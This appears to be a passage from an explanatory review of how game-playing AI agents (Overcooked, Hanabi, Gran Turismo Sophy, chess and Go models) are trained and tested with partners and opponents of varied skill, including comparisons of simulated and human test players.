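Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they block each other unless they move around the ring in the same direction. Forced Coordination separates them, so neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, they do better if they pass onions over a counter. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has an easier route to some of the jobs.

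One agent trained by self-play. Another trained in a group of three, in which the algorithm regularly replaced the weakest member with an altered copy of the best. A third trained with a human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play. For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues used 12 to 17 recorded games played by pairs of people. They built two proxies, each from half of the recordings, and used one for training and the other for testing.

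The first two agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the test proxy. Part of this loss was unavoidable because the proxy played less well than an agent. To measure this part, the researchers trained another agent directly with the test proxy. That agent and the proxy also scored less than two self-play agents, but much more than a self-play agent and the proxy. Much of the loss therefore came from the self-play agent's inability to work with the proxy, rather than from the proxy's own limits.

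Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with a human proxy earned more than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two kitchens. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some kitchens it also did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

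The self-play agents made mistakes much like the waiting cook's. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and would wait for a person to deliver soup from it while she was busy filling the other. In Coordination Ring, they usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with the person until she gave way.

The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents always left the pot by the same route, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. Adapting may be harder for beginners who are still learning the controls. If so, an average over all participants would understate the problem for them.

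The study also left out some of the worst human play. The researchers discarded recordings of pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone, so the human proxies never imitated the weakest teams. In the human study, they removed 41 games with people they judged were not trying to cooperate. Many of these people had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would break it. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but the one over the group-trained agent did not.

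Leaving such people out makes sense when measuring cooperation between willing partners. But a public game will attract people who get in the agent's way for fun, and a novice may do so by accident.

### Skilled partners with different habits

A self-play agent can play badly even with a partner that is good at the game. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents by self-play, changing only the random numbers that started each run. In Coordination Ring, an agent scored 287 on average with a copy of itself but only 41 with an agent from another run. In Forced Coordination, where a soup is worth 20 points, the average fell from 200 to 10.

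All of these agents could play well, so the collapse must come from incompatible habits. For example, one agent may expect to go clockwise and another anticlockwise. A person's lack of skill may therefore have little to do with why she does badly with an agent. An expert used to the other direction could have the same trouble. The best evidence for separating the effects of skill and habits comes from an experiment that varied the skill of an agent's training partners.

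### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) set out to train an agent to work with people without using recordings of human play. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play. Each began with different random numbers, so they could develop different habits. The researchers saved copies of the agents during training and kept three copies of each: the untrained agent, the fully trained one, and the one whose score was closest to half the final score. The two earlier copies are checkpoint partners, which stand in for less skilled players. They require no extra training because each agent passes through these stages anyway.

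In the second stage, a new agent trained with all 96 copies, partnered with one chosen at random in each game. The copies no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. It also had a form of memory, which let its behaviour depend on what its partner had done earlier in the game.

Strouse and colleagues used the same five kitchen types, with tomatoes instead of onions. They compared Fictitious Co-Play with self-play, with training in a population of 32 agents that learned together, and with Carroll and colleagues' method of training with a human proxy. They also trained two versions of their own agent with only finished copies as partners. One used the 32 finished copies, and the other used partners with different kinds of neural network to make them more varied.

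The table shows the average number of soups delivered in a game with partners that none of the agents had trained with.

| Test partner | All three copies | Finished copies only | Finished copies, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the weaker copies cut the score by more than half with the human proxy and by almost 90% with untrained partners. An untrained partner contributes very little, so the agent has to do nearly all the work itself in kitchens where that is possible. An agent trained only with experts apparently doesn't learn to do this.

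Removing these copies also reduced the number of partners from 96 to 32, but that is unlikely to explain the drop. In another test, Strouse and colleagues varied the number of separately trained agents. With only four, and therefore 12 partners, the agent delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 different experts. Using more than 32 agents made little further difference.

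It is less clear what the weaker copies taught the agent. The experiment removed the untrained and half-trained copies together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Besides being less skilled, these copies may have had different habits from the finished ones. Strouse and colleagues later analysed games with people and found that people spent much of the time standing still. A self-play agent hardly ever meets a partner who does that, but agents trained with early copies or a human proxy do. The benefit may come partly from learning to work around someone who isn't moving, which is useful with both experts and novices.

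### The same comparison with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. After a tutorial and a solo practice round, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with different agents. They earned ten cents for each soup. The average bonus of $6.74 suggests that a typical participant's teams delivered about 67 soups, or three to four a game.

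Fictitious Co-Play produced significantly higher scores than self-play, population training or training with a human proxy. It also outscored the version without weaker copies, and the statistical evidence was strongest for this difference. Training with weaker copies therefore helped with human partners as well as simulated ones.

After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over every alternative, but only narrowly over the agent trained with a human proxy (p = 0.047). They also preferred the proxy-trained agent to the population-trained one, although their teams delivered similar numbers of soups with both, so score alone didn't explain their preferences. One participant noticed that some partners moved around her, while others got stuck until she moved.

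Fictitious Co-Play used no human data and still did better than training with a human proxy. This suggests that much of the benefit of a human proxy comes from exposing the agent to a wider range of situations, rather than from the proxy's resemblance to a person. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation unlikely. But Strouse and colleagues' proxy learned from only a few recorded games, so a better one might have changed the ranking.

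A high team score can also hide a poor partnership. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for multiplayer experiments, describes an Overcooked study in which scores stayed about level as people played more games with an agent. The agent could do most of the work alone, so any improvement in the person's play had little effect on the score. If a novice's team delivers eight soups, the agent may have helped her contribute, or it may have made seven of them itself. Forced Coordination is a useful test because the agent can't succeed there by ignoring her.

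### When weak partners make training worse

Weaker partners help a lot, but two later methods show why training with as many as possible can go wrong.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that tries to work out what kind of partner it has. The method trains a model on recorded games between many agents to predict their next actions, then groups the agents' styles into types. TALENTS learns a response to each type. During a game, it compares what its partner does with what each type would do, and gives more weight to the types that match well. It never rules out a type, so it can switch if the partner changes approach.

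The researchers tested this in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders. In their version of the ring kitchen, TALENTS scored 596 with unfamiliar simulated partners, while a simpler agent trained directly with the same population, including the half-trained copies in it, scored 289. In Forced Coordination, the simpler agent did better, scoring 56 to TALENTS's 34.

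The researchers blame ineffective partners for this reversal. If neither cook can deliver a soup alone and one does nothing useful, the team scores almost nothing whatever the other does. The agent then gets hardly any feedback about which of its actions were good. TALENTS made this worse by favouring training partners with whom it had scored badly, so it spent much of its training with partners who could teach it very little.

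Kang and colleagues controlled more carefully how bad their partners were. They penalized a partner for approaching a chosen situation in the game, such as a particular place in the kitchen. The partner then learned to complete the task competently in another way. But if the penalty covered something essential, such as picking up a plate, the partner became nearly useless. Their method estimates how much each penalty lowers the partner's score and gradually stops using the most damaging ones. Without this selection, the agent's average score in Counter Circuit when paired with agents from other training runs fell from 168 to 119.

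The table compares this method, state blocking, with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play. A "stranger" is an agent trained by the same method in a separate run.

| Kitchen | Self-play: copy / stranger | Fictitious Co-Play: copy / stranger | State blocking: copy / stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
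| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play did much better than self-play when paired with strangers but worse when paired with copies of itself, so its flexibility seems to have hurt its play with copies. State blocking mostly avoided this trade-off. The comparison may underrate Fictitious Co-Play, though, because Kang and colleagues trained all but two of the methods for 30 million steps, while Strouse and colleagues had trained each of their agents for a billion. Every stranger in the table is a trained agent, so the scores show how well the methods handle unfamiliar habits, not beginners.

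An agent can also fail to learn because its training partner is too good. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a competent human proxy from the start, most of them never learned to cook properly because the proxy earned the reward for them. The researchers had to start with self-play and introduce the proxy gradually. An agent with this fault might seem adequate when paired with an experienced player but do very badly with a novice, who needs it to do its share.

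### Recent tests with people, and the missing split by skill

Most of the newer methods have also done well with people. The TALENTS researchers recruited 119 participants, who each played three four-minute rounds in one kitchen with three different agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both the simpler agent and GAMMA, an earlier method that generates artificial training partners. The researchers removed inactive participants and unreliable answers. Judging by their statistics, this left about 86 people in the score comparison and about 64 in the ratings. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same number of participants and identical test results, so it is a shorter account of the same study, not a replication.

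Kang and colleagues tested state blocking with 40 people, who didn't know which agent they were playing with. State blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated it the smoothest to work with. Teams with people generally scored less than teams of agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to participants' varied experience of Overcooked. Their main results combine all participants, so they don't show which agents coped best with the inexperienced ones.

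Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained an agent that chooses among several distinct patterns of action to suit its partner. Of the 30 people they recruited, 24 completed two sessions, one with this agent and one with an earlier method called HiPT. Teams with the new agent scored higher in every kitchen. The paper reports gains of 22% to 47%, but the average scores it lists give gains of about 30% to 75%. The largest percentage gain, in Forced Coordination, was from 20 points to 35, which is less than one extra soup.

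Another 2026 paper, *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, also compares a new agent with HiPT in games with people. Its scores for a third method, DIAYN, match those of Ahmad and colleagues to the decimal place in all five kitchens. The two papers evidently share some simulation results. They may also share participants, so it is safer not to count their human studies as two independent successes.

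Another method, CECP, trains an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that CECP scored higher than the alternatives in both kitchens where people played with it. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. With simulated partners, it did better on average in the five standard kitchens, even though it hadn't trained in them. Varying the setting may therefore teach an agent some of the same flexibility as varying the partner.

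All these human studies report their main results as averages over participants, not separately for beginners and experienced players. Averages can hide a large difference between the two groups. Suppose half the participants are beginners. One agent delivers eight soups with experienced players and two with beginners, while another delivers five with each. Both average five, but the second is much better for a public made up mostly of beginners.

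Researchers could often make the split without recruiting anyone else. A solo practice round like the one in Strouse and colleagues' study could give a rough measure of skill if researchers recorded how quickly people completed it. The split is even easier with simulated partners. Ahmad and colleagues tested their agent with early, intermediate and fully trained copies, whose relative skill they knew, but then averaged the results across all three.

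Strouse and colleagues' experiment shows that weaker training partners improve an agent's average results with people. It doesn't show that the improvement is largest for the least skilled people, though the scores with untrained partners make that plausible.

### Hanabi with players of mixed skill

Habits matter even more in Hanabi, where players depend on a few hints to know which of their own cards to play. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play. A copy of the agent follows the same convention, but a person would take the hint to be about colour and might discard the card.

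Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tackled this problem in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They first trained a model on records of human games to imitate people. They improved it with a search for better moves that stayed close to what people would do, so that it covered several levels of skill. They then trained an agent as a best response to this model, again keeping its play human-like. During a game, the agent also searched ahead for moves close to human play.

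The agent played with a varied group of people who hadn't practised with it, and its teams scored higher than those of human experts playing with such people. In a separate experiment, experts played repeatedly with this agent and with a simpler one that was a best response to an imitation model. They did better with the new agent.

A good way to judge how well an agent handles weak partners is to compare its scores with those of human experts playing with the same partners. Suppose a Hanabi agent scores 24 out of 25 with its own copy and 14 with a particular beginner. If experts average only 12 with that beginner, the agent is doing well despite the drop. The Overcooked studies mostly compare agents with one another, so they can show which agent is best but not whether any is as good a partner as an experienced person.

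The restriction to human-like play probably matters most for beginners. They already have trouble remembering ordinary hints, whereas an expert might work out an unusual one from the agent's earlier moves.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

An opponent's mistake can hurt the agent even in a competitive game like racing. If the agent runs into a driver who brakes early, the stewards may also penalize the agent.

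*Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in the development of Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo. Ordinary self-play, in which the agent raced only copies of itself, didn't prepare it for people, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier than it would when entering a difficult corner. The copies all braked at nearly the same point, so following them closely had always been safe.

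The researchers instead gave it a mixed set of opponents, including agents from earlier experiments and the game's own computer drivers, which were slower. These opponents served much the same purpose as the half-trained cooks in Fictitious Co-Play, exposing the agent to cars that slowed down where it would not.

In July 2021, four Sophy cars raced four of the best human Gran Turismo drivers in a three-race team contest. The human team won by 86 points to 70. The researchers then improved the training and the set of opponents, enlarged the neural network and adjusted the rewards. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Because the researchers made all these changes between the two contests, the results don't show how much the improved set of opponents contributed.

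The champions were also about as precise as human drivers get. If a fraction of a second's difference in braking caused trouble, ordinary drivers would be a much harder test, because they brake at different points from one lap to the next, turn in too late, and spin without warning.

Sony released Sophy in Gran Turismo 7 for a limited period in February 2023, with races at beginner, intermediate and expert level. It became a regular feature that November, and a third version followed in a paid expansion in December 2025.

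Few people enjoy racing opponents who disappear at the first corner, so difficulty levels can make a much stronger agent more enjoyable to race. But they also make it more important that the agent can handle imprecise drivers. A Sophy car at full speed would soon leave a beginner behind and might not meet her again until it lapped her. A car that matches her pace spends the whole race within a few metres of her and has to cope with every mistake she makes. A slower agent therefore needs more practice with poor drivers than a fast one. The number of collisions per race at each difficulty level would show whether it had practised enough, which lap times wouldn't.

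## Whether simulated weaker players can stand in for people

Measuring how often a racing agent collides with novices takes many laps with novices. People cost money to recruit, and they soon stop being novices. Researchers therefore use programs that play badly for most of their testing across the range of skill.

A strong program that blunders at random can match a beginner's error rate and still be a poor substitute for the beginner. Suppose a chess beginner always takes a piece when she can, and this is a mistake on ten of her next 100 moves. A program that blunders at random on one move in ten makes about as many mistakes, but it would blunder on all ten of those moves only about once in ten billion tries. An agent can notice the beginner's habit and set a trap for her, but it can't predict the program's next blunder. Similarly, a cooking agent can work around a partner who always forgets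 the plates, but not one who forgets them at random.

### Random errors, half-trained copies and limited search

The simplest way to make a weak player is to replace some of a strong program's moves with random ones, as Epstein did with Hoyle's trainers. The error rate is easy to adjust, but the errors are as likely on easy moves as on hard ones. The program may fail to recapture a queen and then find a brilliant combination, which a beginner would hardly ever do.

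A milder version chooses among moves that the program considers reasonable. A program that uses tree search spends more visits on promising moves. If it has spent N_i visits on move i, it can play that move with probability

N_i^z / (N_1^z + N_2^z + … )

where z sets its strength. With visits of 80, 15 and 5, it plays its favourite move 96% of the time when z is 2, 80% when z is 1, and a third of the time when z is 0. Its mistakes are less absurd than random moves, but they still don't come from any mistaken idea.

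Half-trained copies are more consistent, because a network with fixed parameters ranks the possible moves the same way each time it is given the same position. But that ranking comes from unfinished reinforcement learning, so a half-trained agent in a cooking game may fetch onions well and never pick up a dish. Few people would have that gap after a tutorial.

Developers of chess programs more often limit the search to a few moves ahead. The program then finds every threat within those moves and none beyond them. A beginner, by contrast, can overlook an attack on her queen and still follow a long series of checks.

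In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested whether such programs make the same moves as weak players. They sorted games from Lichess, a chess website, into nine rating bands from 1,100 to 1,900 and took about 500,000 positions from each. They then counted how often each program chose the same move as the human player.

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time, depending on its search limit and the players' rating. Every reported version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. Limiting the search made Stockfish easier to beat but did not make it play more like a weak human player.

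Saved copies of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, did no better at imitating weak players. An early copy matched at most 26% of moves in any rating band, while a much later one matched about 40% in every band. The stronger copy was therefore better at predicting the moves of even the players rated 1,100.

These results concern how closely simulated players resemble people, but a partner can be useful in training without that resemblance. Training with half-trained partners made the Fictitious Co-Play agent much better at playing with people, perhaps because it gave the agent practice with a partner that stood still. A test partner, however, is meant to show how the agent will do with people.

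### Models trained on human games

McIlroy-Young and colleagues had more success with Maia, a set of nine networks, each trained on 12 million human games from one rating band. Maia predicts the move a person would make, not the best move. It doesn't search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. Each network was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on. Accuracy peaked at 50.8% for the network trained on players rated 1,100 and at 52.9% for the one trained on players rated 1,900.

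Nine separate networks may predict that people improve erratically, with players at one level finding the right move, players at the next blundering, and players at the level after that finding it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The probability that Maia-2 gave to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of randomly sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

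The table shows how often several programs matched human moves in Tang and colleagues' test. The "skilled" group contains players rated up to 1,600, including the weakest.

| Program | Skilled | Advanced | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, shallow search (depth 3) | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, deeper search (depth 15) | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, weaker copy | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
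| Leela, strongest copy | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia for players rated 1,100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia for players rated 1,900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Maia-3, the current successor, matched 57.1% of human moves in a set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for Allie, the previous best program (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining such models with search, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves. Part of the improvement comes from giving the network the preceding positions as well as the current one, since a player's recent moves are a clue to her plan.

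A score of 57% is better than it sounds. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position. If she plays one move 60% of the time and another 40%, even a perfect model can predict her move there only 60% of the time.

However, Maia-3's advantage over earlier programs grows with the players' rating, so it is smallest for the weak players that these tests most need it to predict. *Otter* (2026) describes another model that uses the history of the game. It improved on Maia-2 by about three percentage points both for masters and for players rated up to 1,600, but it still predicted the masters more accurately (57.1% against 54.7%). Weak players may be inherently less predictable, in which case better models won't close the gap.

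The training data also leave out some typical mistakes. Monroe and colleagues discarded moves made with little time left on the clock, when many players blunder. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) takes the clock into account and also predicts how long a person will think. It has a separate set of models for each band of 100 rating points, and it predicted moves in fast games better than Maia-2 in every band.

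Another problem arises when a program that predicts people's moves has to choose its own. Suppose 40% of beginners find the right move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A program that always plays the most likely move will play the right one, so it may be stronger than the people it models. If it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities, it blunders as often as they do, but it combines different people's errors. It may fall for a trap on one move and avoid the same trap five moves later.

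A model of one particular person would be more consistent. According to *Matilda*, adapting the original Maia to an individual took at least 5,000 of that person's games, while a newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20. A developer could use Maia4All to simulate a panel of players, each with their own habits, although a complete newcomer won't have played even 20 games.

### A weak player's moves without a weak player's ignorance

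In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2's internals to find out why it plays worse when set to a low rating. They collected over a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They then trained probes (simple classifiers) on the network's internal numbers to detect 172 facts about the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat.

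The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a choice of move. At the lowest setting, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Even before the retraining, the network had encoded the threats at its low-rated setting but didn't use them to choose its moves.

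A beginner may not notice a threat, whereas Maia-2 imitates the moves that weak players make. This difference does not affect a test as long as the moves are the same, and Maia-2 learned from enough human games to get many of them right. It could matter when an agent creates positions that rarely occur between people. Maia-2's moves there depend on how its imitation of weak play extends to unfamiliar positions, and its mistakes may not be the ones a person would make.

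### Agreement and strength in Go

Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, built a program that estimates a Go player's rank from her moves. It gives each move a score, β, and averages the scores of several moves by players of the same rank. If two ranks have average scores β₁ and β₂, the model gives the first a probability of

e^β₁ / (e^β₁ + e^β₂)

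of being the stronger. Training adjusts the scores until stronger ranks have higher averages. To place an unknown player, the program averages her scores and picks the rank with the closest average.

Given 15 games, the estimator picked the correct rank out of 11 more than 80% of the time. An earlier method reached only 49% after 100 games. From a single game, the estimator came within one rank nearly 80% of the time. A developer could use it to check whether a simulated player's games look like those of the intended rank. However, the estimator relies on an average, so a player that mixes very good moves with very bad ones might pass this check.

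Chen and colleagues also used the scores to make a strong program play at a chosen rank, by steering its search towards moves with a suitable score. It matched 51.33% of human moves, compared with 42.56% for the method that picks moves at random in proportion to a power of their search visits.

At full strength, the same program agreed with 50.35% of human moves, only about one point less than the adjusted program. For the weakest players tested, the adjusted program agreed with 48.2% of moves, the full-strength program with 46.9%, and the randomly weakened program with 36.6%. Random weakening therefore made the program much less like the people it was supposed to represent.

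High agreement didn't guarantee the right strength either. An earlier version of the adjusted program agreed with 52.9% of human moves, the most of any version. But it won at most 6% of its games against a program set to 5 dan, a fairly strong amateur rank, whichever rank it aimed for. Its search considered moves that people rarely play, and the estimator had never learned to score those. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding an artificial bottom rank whose moves are random. The win rate then ranged from 4% at the lowest setting to 74% at the highest.

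Tests of agreement can miss this kind of fault because every position in them comes from a human game. After each move, the program goes on to another position that people reached, whereas in a real game it has to continue from its own mistakes.

The estimator doesn't cover beginners. Amateur Go ranks rise from about 18 kyu to 1 kyu, then continue through the dan ranks. Chen and colleagues left out everyone below 5 kyu because weaker players' ranks change too quickly to be reliable labels. *Matilda* describes a network for KataGo that imitates human moves at a chosen strength, which gives Go a counterpart to Maia.

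### Slow reactions and imprecise perception

Many games have no archive of human play like that of chess or Go. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) instead uses simulated players with some of the physical limits that people have. In its game, one partner controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

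Each simulated player sees the craft's position about 80 to 110 milliseconds late. A key press takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect, and the player must then wait before starting a new action. The player also can't detect small changes in speed or tilt. These limits are based on research on human reactions and perception, and they vary between players. Each player learns to land as well as it can within its limits.

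This makes it more like a practised player with human physical limits than a beginner. It makes mistakes because it acts late and on imprecise information, not because it misunderstands how to land. A beginner has the same limits and may also wrongly think she should keep the engine on all the way down.

Simmons and colleagues compared these players with 20 people who were new to the game and flew alone. Across 22 measures of how they played, the distance from the people was 4.1 for simulated players with the limits and 7.4 for those without. Two random halves of the human group were about 1.2 apart. The limits therefore made the simulated players more human-like, though they were still easy to tell from people.

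The simulated players also varied less than people in some ways. People held the main engine on for an average of 562 milliseconds at a time, with a standard deviation of 171 between people. The constrained players averaged 353 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only 49. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, about twice as long as either kind of simulated player. Newcomers may need that time to work out which thruster to press, a step the model's delays don't represent.

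### GAMMA and the missing tomatoes

Another approach is to train a model that can generate any number of different partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for Overcooked with a method called GAMMA. One network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaved. A second network predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, often with a style between those in the recordings.

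The recordings used to train the generator can come from simulated players, people or both. When they have only a few human games, Liang and colleagues train the generator on simulated play first, then adjust it with the human data. They compress the human games into numbers, average these, and choose new partners from around that average, so the agent trains mostly with partners that resemble people.

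Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people, about half of whom called themselves novices at Overcooked. They played in two of the harder kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new version of it in which players can make onion or tomato soup. The table shows their teams' average scores. Maximum Entropy Population and CoMeDi are two other ways to create a varied population of simulated partners.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: original / GAMMA | Onion or tomato: original / GAMMA |
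|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 / 58 | 34 / 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 / 72 | 27 / 35 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 76 / 81 | 64 / 88 |
| Human recordings only | 54 / 60 | 85 / 78 |
| Simulated and human recordings | – / 91 | – / 93 |

The generator improved the average score with all three simulated populations in both kitchens, although one of the gains, from 76 to 81, could be chance. The version that combined simulated and human recordings did best. The paper claims that it beat the strongest competing methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in the paper's table give 20% and 9%, and the 9% isn't statistically significant.

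CoMeDi scored low in the second kitchen because its players never learned to use tomatoes. If one cook makes onion soup and the other makes tomato soup, they can permanently ruin a pot, and CoMeDi's method avoids putting such incompatible players in the same population. The generator learned from these players' games. It could blend the strategies in them but didn't produce the missing one, so its partners didn't use tomatoes either. The agent had therefore never trained with a partner who used tomatoes when it played with people who did.

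### Choosing test partners and setting a floor

More partners don't necessarily make a better test, because two simulated cooks may move around the kitchen differently and still need the same help. ZSC-Eval, a benchmark for zero-shot coordination, trains candidate partners with rewards for various habits, finds a best response to each, and selects partners whose best responses differ. It then compares an agent's score with each partner to the score of that partner's best response, so that a partner's incompetence doesn't count against the agent.

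Knott and colleagues proposed unit tests for Overcooked agents in 2021, borrowing the idea from software engineering. Each test puts the agent in a specific awkward situation, such as a partner standing still in front of the pot holding a plate, and checks whether the agent behaves reasonably. The test needs only a situation that a person could plausibly cause, not a realistic model of a whole person. Unit tests can also expose faults that don't show up in an average score, but only if someone has thought of the situation.

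Researchers also have to decide how weak the worst partner should be. They could assume that people have basic competence and exclude partners who earn less than about a third of the full reward. Simmons and colleagues set a similar floor when they adapted Fictitious Co-Play to the landing game, reasoning that the agent learns nothing from a partner so weak that it crashes the craft whatever the agent does. Their weakest checkpoint partners had reached 33% of peak learning, whereas Strouse and colleagues included completely untrained ones.

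That is a good reason for a floor in training, but a weaker one in testing. The agent doesn't have to learn anything from a test, and some newcomers will crash repeatedly in their first few minutes. The percentage is also a poor guide to how a partner plays. A partner who works slowly throughout and one who works well but stands idle for two-thirds of the game may earn similar rewards but need different help. A better way to set the floor would be to record newcomers' first games and include partners as weak as the weakest newcomer.

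Sometimes the data limit how weak a simulated player can be, even though nobody chose that limit. The original Maia's lowest rating band starts at 1,100, but about 5% of Lichess players were rated below 1,000. Carroll and colleagues trained their human proxies without recordings of the weakest pairs, which they had discarded.

### Whether simulated and human tests rank agents alike

If a developer only wants to choose between agents, a simulated player needs to rank them in the same order as people would, but it doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. Several studies compared agents using both simulated players and people.

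| Agents compared | Result with simulated players | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play or training with a human proxy (Carroll and colleagues) | Proxy training better | Proxy training better overall, by less |
| Fictitious Co-Play with or without weaker copies (Strouse and colleagues) | Better with them | Better with them |
| State blocking or other methods (Kang and colleagues) | State blocking best with strangers | State blocking best in all five kitchens |
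| Simulated populations with or without GAMMA (Liang and colleagues) | GAMMA better or equal | GAMMA better in all six comparisons, five of them significant |
| GAMMA with human data or training with a human proxy (Liang and colleagues) | Little difference with a human proxy | GAMMA far better in one kitchen, unclear in the other |
| Hand-written rules or a language model in a shooting game (Hösch and colleagues) | Rules slightly ahead | Language model ahead, by 23 wins to 12 |

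The agreement in the first four rows is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of these comparisons test whether a new method beats older ones. Researchers usually develop a method with simulated partners and run a human study once it works, so we rarely learn how people would have ranked the methods that failed in simulation. These studies therefore can't show whether simulated tests reject some agents that people would have liked.

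The fifth row gives a clearer reason for caution. An agent trained with a human proxy can learn to exploit that kind of proxy, so testing it with another one can overstate how well it plays with people. GAMMA did not do much better than an agent trained this way when each played with a held-out human proxy, but with people in Counter Circuit, GAMMA scored 91 and the other agent 54. Liang and colleagues also tested both agents with self-play partners that neither had trained with, and GAMMA did better, so the less human-like partners gave the more accurate ranking in this case. But GAMMA's generator had learned partly from simulated players, so this test may have favoured GAMMA, just as the human proxy favoured the other agent.

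A simulated test also revealed a bad design in Liang and colleagues' early experiments. They tried adjusting the whole generator to the human recordings instead of only the part that predicts actions. In the kitchen with tomatoes, the agent from the full adjustment scored 34 with people, while the agent from the partial one scored 104. The lower-scoring agent had also done poorly with simulated partners, so a developer could have rejected it without recruiting anyone.

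Human studies don't always agree, which limits how closely any simulated ranking can match them. Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play beat training with a human proxy. Liang and colleagues found the opposite in both kitchens they tested, by 54 to 26 and 85 to 34. The two studies used different kitchens, and Liang and colleagues' version of Fictitious Co-Play had 24 training partners instead of 96 and much less training. Regardless of the test partners, a ranking of two methods may therefore depend on how well each research group implemented them.

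Simmons and colleagues planned a more direct check but had not yet run it when they posted their paper. One hundred people, who did not have to be good at games, would each fly with four kinds of agent: one trained with the constrained players, one trained with Fictitious Co-Play's checkpoints, one trained with a population of other agents, and one that learned together with a single partner. Each person would first fly alone, so the researchers could rank the agents separately for weak and strong players.

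The simulated results support only one firm prediction for this study, that the agents that had learned with a single partner will come last with people too. Averaged over all the simulated partners, those agents scored 228, while the first three kinds of agent scored 251, 244 and 252. If the prediction holds, that will support testing with simulated partners. The order of the other three will be weak evidence either way, because their simulated scores were so close.

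## How to choose the people an agent is tested with

The dispute over test players is easier to settle once a developer says who will use the agent and what for. A practice opponent for a professional team has to be good against professionals. An opponent that comes with a video game has to cope with whoever buys the game, few of whom will be experts.

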